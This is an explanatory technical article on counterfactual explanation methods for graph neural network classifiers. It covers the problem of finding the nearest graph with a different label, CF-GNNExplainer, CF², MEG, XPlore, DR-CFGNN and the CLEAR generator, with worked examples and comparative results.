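# Counterfactual explanations built on graph structure: CLEAR, RCExplainer and related methods

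## What a counterfactual explanation of a graph classifier is

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision names a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. In the usual example, software refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000, and the explanation is that it would have approved her if her income had been £45,000. This tells her how the decision depends on her income without describing the inside of the software, which may contain millions of parameters.

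Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explanations of this form for automated decisions. They borrowed from philosophy the idea of the "closest possible world" and turned it into a search problem. Hold the trained classifier f fixed, take the original input x and a desired output y′, and look for the new input x′ that minimises

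λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises an output far from the desired one, and the second penalises distance from the original input. The search repeats with an increasing weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. The nearest earlier work they name, by David Martens and Foster Provost, deleted words from web documents until a classifier stopped labelling them "adult", but it could not add words.

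Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. Researchers have since applied these aims to graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. In *CLEAR*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022) imagine a model that predicts from a research team's collaboration network whether the team will win a grant. If the counterfactual network has more edges, the team leader might encourage more collaboration. In *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations*, Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues (2022) describe a classifier that rejects the antibiotic cephalexin as a treatment for an infection. The edits that reverse this prediction turn the molecule into amoxicillin. Both examples are illustrations, not deployed systems.

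A counterfactual can also be used to check the classifier. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. The nearest counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, which is evidence that the prediction depended on it. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of what the decision depends on.

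### Graphs and graph neural networks

Two matrices describe a graph G with N nodes. The adjacency matrix A is N × N, with a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix X has one row of numbers for each node, which might describe the properties of an atom in a molecule.

The target model, meaning the trained classifier whose decisions need explaining, is usually a graph neural network (GNN). A GNN works by message passing. Each node starts with its row of X as its embedding, the vector that represents it inside the network. In every layer, as Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, set it out, the network computes a message along each edge, combines the messages that arrive at each node, and updates the node's embedding from the combined message and the old embedding:

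new hᵢ = UPDATE(hᵢ, AGGREGATE of MESSAGE(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all neighbours j of i)

Different choices of these functions give different GNN architectures (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*). After three layers, a node's embedding can reflect information from up to three edges away.

In graph classification, the target model gives one label to the whole graph. It pools the node embeddings, for example by adding them up, and converts the result into class probabilities. In node classification, each node gets its own label, and the input is often a single large graph. An explainer (the method that produces the explanation) then usually edits only the neighbourhood of the node being explained, because a three-layer GNN, for example, uses only information within three hops of that node. One exception is *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026), which allows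 changes anywhere in the graph, including to every node's features.

The synthetic dataset BA-2Motifs is a convenient example of graph classification. Luo and colleagues built it to test explainers. They started from random Barabási–Albert graphs, in which new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many edges, and joined a motif to each one. Half the graphs got a five-node cycle, and the other half got a "house", a square with a triangle on top. The motif alone determines the label. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) uses a version with 1,000 graphs, which have 25 nodes and about 25.5 edges on average.

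Every node in BA-2Motifs has the same features, so the target model can only use the edges. A GNN that adds up messages can count each node's neighbours in its first layer and combine these counts over a wider area in later layers, which is enough to do the task. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a three-layer GNN that trained on 800 of the graphs and classified all of the other 200 correctly, but this accuracy doesn't show which edges the network relies on.

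### The nearest graph with another label

Write f(G) for the label that the target model gives to G. The counterfactual problem is to find the graph G′ that

minimises d(G, G′) subject to f(G′) ≠ f(G)

where d is a distance between graphs. Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *GNNX-BENCH*, note that d is typically the number of edges added or deleted, with the set of nodes held fixed. For an undirected graph this equals half the number of entries in which the two adjacency matrices differ, because each edge appears in A twice. With more than two classes, the user can ask for a particular label instead of any other label. Prado-Romero and colleagues go further and collect the nearest graphs for every class other than the original one.

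The two motifs in BA-2Motifs, a five-node cycle and a house, differ by one edge. Adding an edge between any two unconnected nodes of the cycle turns it into a house, and deleting that edge restores the cycle. So if the target model has learned the intended rule, one edit is enough to flip its prediction for any graph in the dataset.

The definition does not require this particular edit, however, because it refers to the label the target model gives, not the true class. If adding an edge between two nodes far from the motif also flips the label, that edit counts as an equally good counterfactual. Villia and colleagues also ask that G′ be plausible, but they note that researchers typically reduce the problem to finding the fewest edits that change the prediction.

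The choice of distance also affects which counterfactual the search finds. In the law-school example, Wachter and colleagues first used plain squared distance, and the search changed earlier grades a lot but exam scores very little. Grades span a much narrower range of numbers, so changing them added little to the distance. When d counts edits to a graph, changing any edge adds the same amount, whether the edge is a chemical bond or a friendship.

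### Why a factual explanation is not enough

Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021) observed in *CF-GNNExplainer* that most early GNN explainers looked for the subgraph most relevant to a prediction, which does not show how to change the prediction. A factual explanation is a part of the input that is enough by itself to keep the label. Kosan and colleagues define it as the smallest subgraph S of G for which f(S) = f(G).

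Deleting a factual explanation does not always flip the label. Suppose the target model has learned to detect houses and outputs "cycle" whenever it detects none. For a graph with a cycle, the model labels the cycle by itself "cycle", so the cycle is sufficient as a factual explanation. But if we delete the cycle's five edges, the remaining graph contains no house, so the model still outputs "cycle".

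Redundancy has the same effect. NO₂ groups can make a molecule mutagenic, and some molecules have two of them. If a single group is enough for the target model to output "mutagenic", deleting one of the two doesn't change the label. Kosan and colleagues therefore separately measure the share of factual explanations whose removal flips the label, which they call necessity.

Prado-Romero and colleagues point out that even when deletion flips the label, the result may be far from the nearest counterfactual. For example, removing a whole house takes six edits, when a single edit would turn it into a cycle.

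### The size of the search

A graph with 25 nodes has 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs of nodes, and each pair either has an edge or does not. That gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible graphs on the same nodes. Many of these are the same graph with the nodes numbered differently, but counting each such graph only once still leaves at least 10⁶⁵.

An explainer can start with the graphs nearest to G rather than try them all. There are 300 graphs one edit away from G, 44,850 at two edits, about 4.5 million at three and about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ at ten. Enumeration is therefore practical only when the nearest counterfactual is very few edits away.

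Villia and colleagues ran such a search as a baseline, trying every combination of up to two edge deletions and two edge additions, which gives about 12 million candidates for a graph with 25 edges. On BA-2Motifs, the search found a one-edit counterfactual for every test graph, in about 0.2 seconds on average. On BBBP, a set of molecules averaging 24 atoms, it succeeded for only 65% of graphs and took about 43 seconds per graph. Villia and colleagues attribute this to more complex graphs and to timeouts.

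Allowing only deletions shrinks the search space, but a graph with M edges still has 2ᴹ subgraphs. With 25 edges, that is about 34 million, which a computer can check. The graphs in REDDIT-BINARY, a dataset of online discussions, average about 498 edges according to *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026), and 2⁴⁹⁸ subgraphs are too many to check.

The usual alternative in machine learning is gradient descent, which calculates how the output responds to a tiny change in each input number and then takes a small step in the best direction. This works for incomes and pixel values, but not for an adjacency matrix, whose entries can only be 0 or 1. The label is also a problem because it stays constant until it suddenly switches. Explainers can use the label's predicted probability instead, which changes smoothly, but the edges remain discrete.

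Wachter and colleagues had this problem with a single variable. Their law-school data coded race as 0 or 1, and gradient descent returned meaningless values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They fixed it by running the search twice, once with race held at 0 and once at 1, and keeping the closer result. A graph on 25 nodes has 300 such variables, so the same fix would take 2³⁰⁰ runs.

A common approach is to relax the problem by replacing each yes-or-no edge with a weight between 0 and 1, so that gradients exist. Luo and colleagues did this to find factual explanations. The weights must eventually become whole edges again, and the label found with fractional edges may change when they do. Ma and colleagues call the space of graph edits "discrete, disorganized, and vast", and many of the differences among explainers come from how they handle it.

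### Validity, size, sparsity and fidelity

Researchers judge the results mainly by four measures. Validity is the share of graphs for which the explainer really changes the label:

validity = (number of graphs with f(G′) ≠ f(G)) / (number of graphs tested)

If the user has asked for a particular label, as in the work of Ma and colleagues, only that label counts as a success. Explanation size is the number of edits. Sparsity relates that number to the size of the input:

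sparsity = d(G, G′) / (size of G)

Here the size of G can be its number of edges. This follows Prado-Romero and colleagues, and *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), a thesis that includes the work on CF-GNNExplainer, likewise describes sparsity as the proportion of the neighbourhood that changes. A low value is therefore good, despite the name. Fidelity is the drop in the target model's confidence in its original label y:

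fidelity = p(y | G) − p(y | G′)

The following toy case has four BA-2Motifs graphs, each with 25 edges and the original label "cycle". The probabilities are invented.

| Graph | Edits | Size | Sparsity | p(cycle), before and after | Fidelity | Label flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One edge added across the cycle | 1 | 0.04 | 0.97, 0.10 | 0.87 | Yes |
| 2 | One edge added outside the cycle | 1 | 0.04 | 0.97, 0.49 | 0.48 | Yes |
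| 3 | Four cycle edges deleted | 4 | 0.16 | 0.95, 0.20 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 4 | Two edges deleted outside the cycle | 2 | 0.08 | 0.99, 0.51 | 0.48 | No |

Validity is 3/4, or 0.75. Graphs 2 and 4 have the same fidelity, but only graph 2 has a counterfactual, so a large drop in confidence is not enough unless the label also changes.

Villia and colleagues average explanation size and fidelity only over graphs for which the explainer succeeded. Here, that gives a mean size of 2 and a mean fidelity of 0.70, and the failure on graph 4 affects only validity. An explainer that fails on all the difficult graphs can therefore appear to give smaller explanations than one that succeeds on them.

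Prado-Romero and colleagues describe a second definition of fidelity, which uses the true label t and ignores confidence. It scores 1 if the target model gives G the label t and 0 if not, then subtracts the same score for G′. For graph 1 this gives 1 − 0 = 1. But if the target model had wrongly labelled a house graph "cycle", and the explainer found an edit that changed the output to "house", the score would be 0 − 1 = −1 even though the explainer succeeded. They consider this a shortcoming because the measure mixes the target model's errors with the explainer's.

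### Graphs as objects and graphs as maps

In all of these examples, the explainer edits the graph. CF-GNNExplainer, CLEAR and RCExplainer do the same. CLEAR trains a generator to produce counterfactual graphs, and RCExplainer derives its explanations from decision boundaries that many graphs share.

Some methods can also use a graph to connect the examples they search. FACE treats each whole example as a node, joins similar examples by edges, and looks for a path from the original example to one with the desired label. The examples can be rows in a table of loan applicants.

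The two uses can occur together. GCFExplainer, as Prado-Romero and colleagues describe it, builds a large map in which every node is a graph and an edge joins two graphs that differ by one edit. It then takes random walks over this map to find a small set of counterfactuals that are close to as many input graphs as possible.

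## Finding the smallest edit to one graph

One way to find a counterfactual is to run a new search for every input. CF-GNNExplainer does this by using gradient descent to choose which edges to delete. Later methods also search separately for each input, but they use different objectives and allow different edits.

### How CF-GNNExplainer deletes edges

Lucic and colleagues designed CF-GNNExplainer for node classification. To explain the label of a node, it takes the adjacency matrix A of the node's neighbourhood and multiplies it, entry by entry, by a perturbation matrix P of the same size:

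A′ = P ⊙ A

Each entry of P is either 0, which deletes the edge in that position, or 1, which keeps it. Node features stay the same. The target model also includes each node's own embedding in that node's update, and P does not change this step, so a node that loses all its edges still has its own features.

Lucic and colleagues took the idea from a method for shrinking neural networks, which learns a similar matrix of 0s and 1s to delete weights. CF-GNNExplainer keeps the weights fixed and changes only the graph.

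Gradient descent cannot work directly with 0s and 1s, so CF-GNNExplainer stores a second matrix, P̂, whose entries can be any real number. It applies the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) to each entry, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Values of 0.5 or more become 1, and smaller values become 0. Since σ(0) = 0.5, an edge stays in the graph until its entry in P̂ becomes negative.

The search minimises a loss with two parts:

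loss = L_pred + β × L_dist

L_dist is the number of deleted edges, and β sets the penalty for each deletion. While the target model still predicts the original label y, L_pred equals log p(y | A′), so the loss falls as the model assigns a lower probability to y. Once the label changes, L_pred becomes zero and only the deletion penalty remains.

The loop then runs as follows:

1. Set every entry of P̂ to 1, so that all edges are present.
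2. Round P̂ to get P, and give the graph P ⊙ A to the target model.
3. If the label has changed, and no earlier counterfactual had fewer deletions, save this one.
4. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to P̂, and take a small step that lowers the loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, and return the saved graph.

(The published pseudocode adds the gradient in step 4, but minimising the loss means subtracting it.)

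### A search worked by hand

Suppose the target model classifies a node v as part of a motif when its score is positive. The node's own features contribute −1 to the score. It has three neighbours, a, b and c. The edge to a adds 3, the edge to b adds 1, and the edge to c subtracts 1. A real GNN is more complicated than this invented example.

The original score is −1 + 3 + 1 − 1 = 2, so p(motif) = σ(2) = 0.88. Deleting the edge to a lowers the score to −1 and flips the label, while deleting either of the other edges alone does not flip it. The nearest counterfactual is therefore the graph without the edge to a.

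To get gradients, let each edge count with its unrounded weight σ(p̂), and let 1 − σ(p̂) be the amount of the edge that the search has deleted. For an edge that adds w to the score, the gradient of the loss is

σ′(p̂) × [w(1 − p) − β]

where p is p(motif) with the unrounded weights, and σ′(p̂) is the slope of the sigmoid, which is always positive. If the bracket is positive, the next step weakens the edge. The term w(1 − p) measures how much weakening the edge would reduce the model's confidence, and β is what the deletion costs.

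Every edge starts with weight σ(1) = 0.73, which gives a score of 1.19 and p = 0.77. With β = 0.5, the bracket is 0.20 for a, −0.27 for b and −0.73 for c, so only the edge to a gets weaker. To keep the arithmetic short, the table uses a step size of 5, far larger than Lucic and colleagues used.

| Updates so far | p̂ for a | p̂ for b | p̂ for c | Label after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Motif |
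| 1 | 0.81 | 1.26 | 1.72 | Motif |
| 2 | 0.48 | 1.46 | 2.21 | Motif |
| 3 | −0.05 | 1.60 | 2.58 | Not motif |
| 4 | 0.57 | 1.95 | 2.74 | Motif |

After three updates the entry for a is negative, the edge disappears and the label flips. L_pred is now zero, so the fourth update only reduces the number of deletions, and the edge comes back. The loop therefore has to save counterfactuals as it finds them.

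The result depends on β. With β = 1, all three brackets are negative from the start, so every edge gets stronger and the search finds no counterfactual, although deleting a single edge would have produced one. More generally, gradient descent only follows the slope from its starting point, so it can miss a nearer counterfactual or find none at all.

### What the first experiments found

Lucic and colleagues tested CF-GNNExplainer on three synthetic datasets, each of which is one large graph with planted motifs. Tree-Cycles attaches six-node cycles to a binary tree, Tree-Grid attaches three-by-three grids to a binary tree, and BA-Shapes attaches houses to a Barabási–Albert graph. The target model, a three-layer graph convolutional network (GCN), classified each node by whether it belonged to a motif and, in BA-Shapes, by whether it was at the top, middle or bottom of its house.

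| Dataset | Mean edges in neighbourhood | Validity | Mean edges deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 19 | 79% | 2.1 | 94% |
| Tree-Grid | 34 | 93% | 1.5 | 96% |
| BA-Shapes | 1,106 | 61% | 2.4 | 96% |

The paper reports the share of nodes whose label did not change as "fidelity", and the validity figures here are 100% minus that share. Accuracy is the share of explanations that deleted only edges inside the motif. It covers only nodes that the target model placed in a motif and for which a counterfactual was found. The 96% accuracy for BA-Shapes therefore leaves out the 39% of all nodes for which none was found.

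Repeated random deletion found a counterfactual for every node in all three datasets, but on BA-Shapes it removed 503 edges on average. A simpler baseline deleted every edge attached to the node. On BA-Shapes it removed about 11 edges and flipped 79% of the labels, more than CF-GNNExplainer did. Lucic and colleagues also removed the subgraphs chosen by GNNExplainer, an earlier factual explainer. Removing six-edge subgraphs flipped only 45% of the labels on Tree-Cycles and 18% on BA-Shapes.

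The 2021 results support the claim that when CF-GNNExplainer finds an edit, the edit is small and in the right place. They do not cover real datasets or graph classification, and Lucic and colleagues left a study with human users to future work. Ma and colleagues later adapted the method to graph classification by treating the whole graph as the neighbourhood and giving every node the graph's label.

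The running time grows with K × N², where K is the number of iterations and N is the number of nodes in the neighbourhood. Lucic and colleagues tried several settings and chose 500 iterations and β = 0.5, which produced the most counterfactuals. The method starts a new search for each node, without reusing earlier results, so explaining a thousand nodes takes a thousand searches.

### CF² and the whole pattern

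An explainer that looks for the fewest deletions often returns only part of the pattern behind a prediction. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a molecule that a model labels mutagenic because it contains nitrobenzene, a carbon ring with an NO₂ group attached. Deleting three edges breaks the structure and changes the label, but those three edges do not show a chemist what the structure was. Factual explainers may instead return too much, such as nitrobenzene together with other carbon rings, because including the extra edges does not change the label.

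Their method, CF² (short for "counterfactual and factual"), tries to avoid both problems. It learns one mask over the edges and another over the node features, and whatever the masks select is the explanation. The target model then classifies two graphs: the explanation by itself, and the rest of the graph after the explanation has gone. This gives two measures of strength:

factual strength = p(y | explanation alone)

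counterfactual strength = −p(y | rest of the graph)

Higher values are better for both factual and counterfactual strength. Factual strength is high if the explanation is sufficient for the original label y. Counterfactual strength is close to its maximum of zero if the explanation is necessary, because removing it makes the model assign y a low probability.

CF² turns each strength into a penalty by comparing y with the most probable other label, s:

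L_f = max(0, 0.5 + p(s | explanation) − p(y | explanation))

L_c = max(0, 0.5 + p(y | rest) − p(s | rest))

It then minimises

size of the masks + λ × [α × L_f + (1 − α) × L_c]

In CF², α sets the balance between sufficiency and necessity, and λ sets the weight of the two together against keeping the explanation small. As in CF-GNNExplainer, the masks hold fractions during the search. At the end, CF² keeps the entries above 0.5.

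For example, suppose there are two labels, and the model gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.9 for the explanation alone and 0.6 for the rest of the molecule. Then L_f = max(0, 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.9) = 0, so the explanation is sufficient. But L_c = max(0, 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.4) = 0.7, because the model still outputs "mutagenic" without it. Reducing L_c pushes the search toward an explanation whose removal lowers the probability of "mutagenic" further. L_c only reaches zero when p(mutagenic | rest) is 0.25 or less, so CF² favors a clear change of label over a narrow one.

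Tan and colleagues used the same two tests to score explainers. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of explanations that keep the original label by themselves. The probability of necessity (PN) is the share whose removal changes the label, so it equals validity for an explainer that deletes its explanation. They compared methods on Mutag₀, a set of 2,301 molecules selected so that all the mutagenic molecules, and no others, contain nitrobenzene.

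| Explainer | PN | PS | Mean edges in explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 72% | 97% | 15.0 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 96% | 7% | 7.7 |
| CF² | 97% | 100% | 15.0 |

CF² was barely better than CF-GNNExplainer at changing the label, and it removed about twice as many edges. Its explanations were more often sufficient, meaning that they kept the label on their own. The results were similar on Tree-Cycles, where removing the explanation changed every label with either method, but the explanation alone kept the label in 82% of cases for CF² and 32% for CF-GNNExplainer. CF² is therefore more useful to someone who wants to see the whole pattern than to someone who wants the nearest counterfactual.

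CF² optimises necessity and sufficiency, so it should score well on them, and comparing its explanations with known motifs is more informative. On Mutag₀, CF² recovered 89% of the motif's edges and CF-GNNExplainer recovered 39%, while about 65% of the edges each method chose belonged to the motif. Tan and colleagues also found that a combined PN and PS score ranked the explainers in the same order as agreement with the motifs did on all three datasets where these were known, though they compared only four explainers.

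CF² needs a separate optimisation for every graph, and it has an extra parameter to tune, α. Tan and colleagues fixed α at 0.6 and found that every value they tried between 0 and 1 worked better than 0 or 1 itself. But their λ ranged from 20 on one dataset to 1,000 on another.

### When the new label needs a missing edge

CF-GNNExplainer and CF² can only remove what the graph already has. If nodes i and j have no edge between them, then Aᵢⱼ = 0, and Pᵢⱼ × 0 is 0 whatever value Pᵢⱼ takes. *Beyond Edge Deletion* traces the same problem through the gradient:

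∂loss/∂Pᵢⱼ = ∂loss/∂A′ᵢⱼ × Aᵢⱼ

The first factor may show that adding the edge would help a great deal. But the second factor is zero, so Pᵢⱼ never moves.

*A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces the dataset BA-3Motifs, which adds a fully connected five-node clique to the cycle and house motifs of BA-2Motifs. Turning a cycle into a house still takes one added edge, and no set of deletions can do the same. Turning a cycle into a clique takes five added edges. Deleting edges might still flip the label if the model handles broken cycles poorly, but this would not show the user how to turn a cycle into a house.

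In other cases, even adding edges is not enough. A molecule without an NO₂ group cannot gain one from new bonds between its existing atoms unless it has a spare nitrogen and two spare oxygens. For molecules like those in Mutag₀, Villia and colleagues therefore tested their method only on changes from mutagenic to non-mutagenic, and a single deletion was enough every time.

Deletion is still the usual choice. *ATEX-CF* (2026) describes edge-deletion methods as dominant in research on counterfactual explanations, and *MPGE* (October 2026), a molecular explainer, searches only by deleting fragments.

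### MEG and valid molecules

The first method to address this limit, MEG (Molecular Explanation Generator) by Danilo Numeroso and Davide Bacciu, came from chemistry. MEG builds a counterfactual molecule one change at a time, and it can add atoms as well as remove parts. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward.

According to Ma and colleagues, MEG lists every chemically valid change to the current molecule at each step. A carbon atom can form only four bonds, for example, so MEG never lists a change that would add a fifth. *Explaining Deep Graph Networks with Molecular Counterfactuals* (2020) bases the agent on MolDQN, an existing system for generating molecules, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually lead to. The reward rises as the target model's confidence in the original class falls and as the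 new molecule becomes more similar to the original.

MEG only allows actions that follow the domain's rules, so the search never has to repair an impossible molecule. It also avoids gradients through the adjacency matrix, because every candidate is a whole molecule. The similarity reward favours small changes, but trial and error does not guarantee that MEG finds the smallest one.

MEG requires a lot of computation because it has to train a new agent for each molecule, as *Robust Stochastic Graph Generator for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) points out. Prado-Romero and colleagues add that its reliance on chemical knowledge limits it to molecules. Applying the same approach to a social network would require rules for which changes are valid, and social networks have no equivalent of valence on which to base them.

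### Choosing what the search may change

C2Explainer, which Jiali Ma, Ichigaku Takigawa and Akihiro Yamamoto presented in 2025, goes back to masks over edges and needs no chemistry. It can add edges, but only those in a larger graph that is fixed in advance and also contains the original edges. A mask over this larger graph can switch a missing edge on, just as CF-GNNExplainer switches an existing edge off. *RACE* (2026) describes the resulting counterfactuals as customisable through prior constraints.

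The choice of this larger graph affects both the size of the search and the edits it can find. A graph with 25 nodes and 25 edges has 275 missing edges. If the user allows only 20 of them, the mask has 45 entries instead of 300. But if none of the 20 runs across the cycle in a BA-2Motifs graph, C2Explainer cannot produce the house either. The restriction works well when the user already knows which additions make sense.

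Sometimes the label depends on a node's features rather than its edges. In CiteSeer, a dataset of scientific papers joined by citations, each paper has 3,703 features. When Tan and colleagues removed the edges that CF² had selected for each paper, the label changed for 71% of papers. When they removed selected features instead, it changed for 75%. A search that can edit both edges and features has more ways to change the label. *COMBINEX* (2025), by Flavio Giorgi, Fabrizio Silvestri and Gabriele Tolomei, combines both kinds of edit in one optimisation, so the search does not have to choose between them beforehand. However, someone must then decide how large a change in a feature counts as equal to changing one edge when measuring distance.

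### XPlore: every edge and every feature

*Beyond Edge Deletion* introduces XPlore, which completely removes the restriction on adding edges. XPlore keeps CF-GNNExplainer's loss but swaps the roles of the two matrices. The matrix that the search changes now starts as the adjacency matrix, and the fixed matrix is all ones. A missing edge is an entry that starts at 0, and because the search multiplies it by 1 rather than by 0, its gradient is not forced to 0.

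XPlore rounds edge values before each prediction, so the target model always receives a graph whose edges are either present or absent. Rounding has no useful gradient, so XPlore ignores the rounding step when it passes the gradient back, a common shortcut called a straight-through estimator. An appendix contains a proof that the search settles at a point where no small change lowers the loss, but the proof applies only to the version with fractional edges.

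XPlore also multiplies each node feature by a number the search can change. In one version this number is 0 or 1, which erases or keeps the feature, and in another it can take any value. Multiplication has the same weakness here as it had for edges, because a feature that is 0 stays 0. If a carbon atom's features are 1 for carbon and 0 for nitrogen, the search can shrink the 1 to 0.4, which has no chemical meaning, but it cannot raise the 0 to turn the atom into nitrogen.

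*Beyond Edge Deletion* compared XPlore with six other explainers on 18 datasets, with GCNs as target models. XPlore had the highest validity, or tied for it, on 17 of them. A second experiment separated the contributions of the new kinds of edit:

| Dataset | Deletions only (CF-GNNExplainer) | Deletions and additions | Also free changes to features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-cycles (graph version) | 50.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
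| BZR (molecules) | 19.8% | 98.5% | 100% |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 10.1% | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| BBBP (molecules) | 22.3% | 38.9% | 79.8% |
| PROTEINS | 16.4% | 17.1% | 65.4% |
| AIDS (molecules) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 30.3% |

The first row shows the limit of deletion most clearly. In this dataset the model must distinguish trees from graphs with cycles, and no deletion can create a cycle in a tree. A validity of about one half is what one would expect if deletion worked only on the graphs with cycles. On PROTEINS and AIDS, however, additions made almost no difference, and nearly all the gain came from changing features.

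These figures are a poor guide to how small the edits are. According to the main text, XPlore adds a little random noise to every entry, applies the sigmoid and keeps an edge if the result is at least 0.5. But a missing edge starts at 0, and σ(0) is 0.5, so the noise alone would add about half of all missing edges before the first step. For a tree with 28 nodes, that is roughly 175 extra edges. The appendix describes a different rule, which compares the entries themselves with 0.5 and would leave missing edges out at the start.

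*Beyond Edge Deletion* acknowledges that XPlore generally makes many edits. It argues that similarity of meaning matters more than the number of edits, and measures this similarity by comparing embeddings of the original and counterfactual graphs, using ten embedding methods. By this measure, XPlore's counterfactuals stay closer to the originals than those of other explainers that make about as many edits. Preserving meaning may be a reasonable goal, but it differs from finding the nearest graph.

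XPlore takes little compute to run. It trains no model of its own, and on average it needed at most about 15 calls to the target model per graph. However, it needs access to the target model's gradients, and its matrix has an entry for every pair of nodes, so a graph with 10,000 nodes would need 100 million entries. It also uses no domain knowledge, so the molecules it produces can break the valence rules that MEG enforces.

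### DR-CFGNN: take apart, then complete

Villia, Gouidis and their co-authors published DR-CFGNN in June 2026. It looks for sensible additions in another way, borrowing from link prediction, which predicts the missing edges of an incomplete network, such as future friendships in a social network. The search has two main stages.

In the first stage, a factual explainer called SubgraphX finds the part of the graph that supports the original label. SubgraphX tries many subgraphs and scores each by its contribution to the prediction. DR-CFGNN then deletes a few edges from this part, or none. The deletions only need to weaken the original pattern, and the label does not have to flip yet.

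The second stage adds edges. Before explaining any predictions, DR-CFGNN trains a link predictor on a collection of graphs. The predictor sees some of each graph's edges and learns to distinguish the remaining edges from unconnected pairs of nodes. One version also receives the graph's class during training. When explaining a prediction, the user can give this version the desired class instead of the graph's own, and it proposes edges typical of that class. DR-CFGNN adds random combinations of the most likely edges and keeps each resulting graph that the target model gives the new label.

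For a BA-3Motifs graph with a cycle, the predictor usually proposed one or two edges when the desired class was "house". When the desired class was "clique", some counterfactuals had four or five added edges, which never happened for "house". This is good evidence that the predictor had learned what each class looks like. The user can rule out edges that make no sense in the domain by marking them as impossible during training.

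A search usually finds several counterfactuals, and DR-CFGNN ranks them by fidelity × cos²(0.25(x − 1)), where x is the number of edits. The second factor is 1 for one edit, 0.77 for three, 0.29 for five and nearly zero for seven. A counterfactual with five edits therefore ranks above one with a single edit only if its fidelity is more than three times as high.

On BBBP, Villia and colleagues report a validity of 81% with an average of three edits. The comparison with the exhaustive search from the previous section is the most revealing. The times below are per graph, and those for DR-CFGNN include running SubgraphX, which takes most of the time. In the Twitter and Graph-SST5 datasets, each graph represents a sentence, with words as nodes and the sentiment as the label.

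| Dataset | Exhaustive: validity | Edits | Seconds | DR-CFGNN: validity | Edits | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 100% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 87% | 1.5 | 33 |
| BBBP | 65% | 1.6 | 43 | 81% | 3.0 | 61 |
| Twitter | 44% | 1.4 | 59 | 42% | 4.5 | 88 |
| Graph-SST5 | 54% | 1.4 | 46 | 48% | 3.6 | 63 |

DR-CFGNN clearly found more counterfactuals than the exhaustive search only on BBBP. On the other three datasets, the exhaustive search had higher validity, made fewer edits and took less time. The edit counts are not quite comparable, because each average covers only the successful cases and the exhaustive search never tries more than a few edits. But all of these graphs are small, averaging about 20 to 25 nodes, and the exhaustive search would fall behind on larger ones.

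The stronger argument for DR-CFGNN is that 90% of its edits on BA-2Motifs touched the motif, compared with 60% for the exhaustive search. Edits to the motif are easier to understand, but they do not necessarily describe the target model better, because its predictions may depend on edges elsewhere.

Villia and colleagues suggest replacing SubgraphX with a faster factual explainer. They also tried removing unlikely edges from the graph before the search, which cut SubgraphX's time on Twitter from 81 to 47 seconds but lowered validity from 42% to 36%.

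### Hypergraphs and typed edges

All of these methods assume that each edge joins two nodes and that all edges are of the same kind. A research paper with five authors fits this poorly because it joins five people at once. Hypergraphs allow an edge to join more than two nodes, and *Counterfactual Explanations for Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2026) extends counterfactual explanation to neural networks that classify hypergraphs. *RACE* (September 2026) handles graphs with several types of node and edge. Its edits apply to a type of relation, so an explanation can show which type a prediction depends on.

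## CLEAR: a trained generator of counterfactual graphs

CLEAR trains a neural network on many graphs, and the trained network can then turn a new graph into a counterfactual in a single pass, whereas CF-GNNExplainer and MEG start from scratch for every input. Ma and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS in 2022. CLEAR extends a base model, CLEAR-VAE, with an auxiliary variable as an extra input, intended to keep the counterfactuals consistent with cause and effect.

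### Variational autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, the latent vector Z, and the decoder rebuilds the input from Z. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in Z, and the decoder receives a random draw from the distributions these define. Training also pulls these distributions toward a simpler one, the prior, so that draws from the prior decode into something like the training data.

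The latent vector helps with the problem that edges are discrete, because its entries are real numbers, which gradient descent can work with. The vector is drawn at random, but gradients can still pass through μ and σ because the program computes it as Z = μ + σ × ε, where ε is random noise.

### From a graph to its counterfactual

An ordinary VAE learns to return its input. CLEAR-VAE learns to return a graph that is close to the input but has a desired label, Y*. It works as follows:

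1. The encoder receives the node features X, the adjacency matrix A and the desired label Y*. A graph-convolution layer computes an embedding for each node and averages these into one vector for the whole graph. Further layers turn this vector into a mean and a variance for each of the 32 entries of Z.
2. The program draws Z at random from this distribution.
3. The decoder receives Z and Y*. One network outputs the new node features X′, and another outputs Â, a matrix with a probability between 0 and 1 for every possible edge.
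4. For each pair of nodes, a weighted coin toss with the probability in Â decides whether the counterfactual G′ has an edge there.

Drawing Z again gives another counterfactual for the same input.

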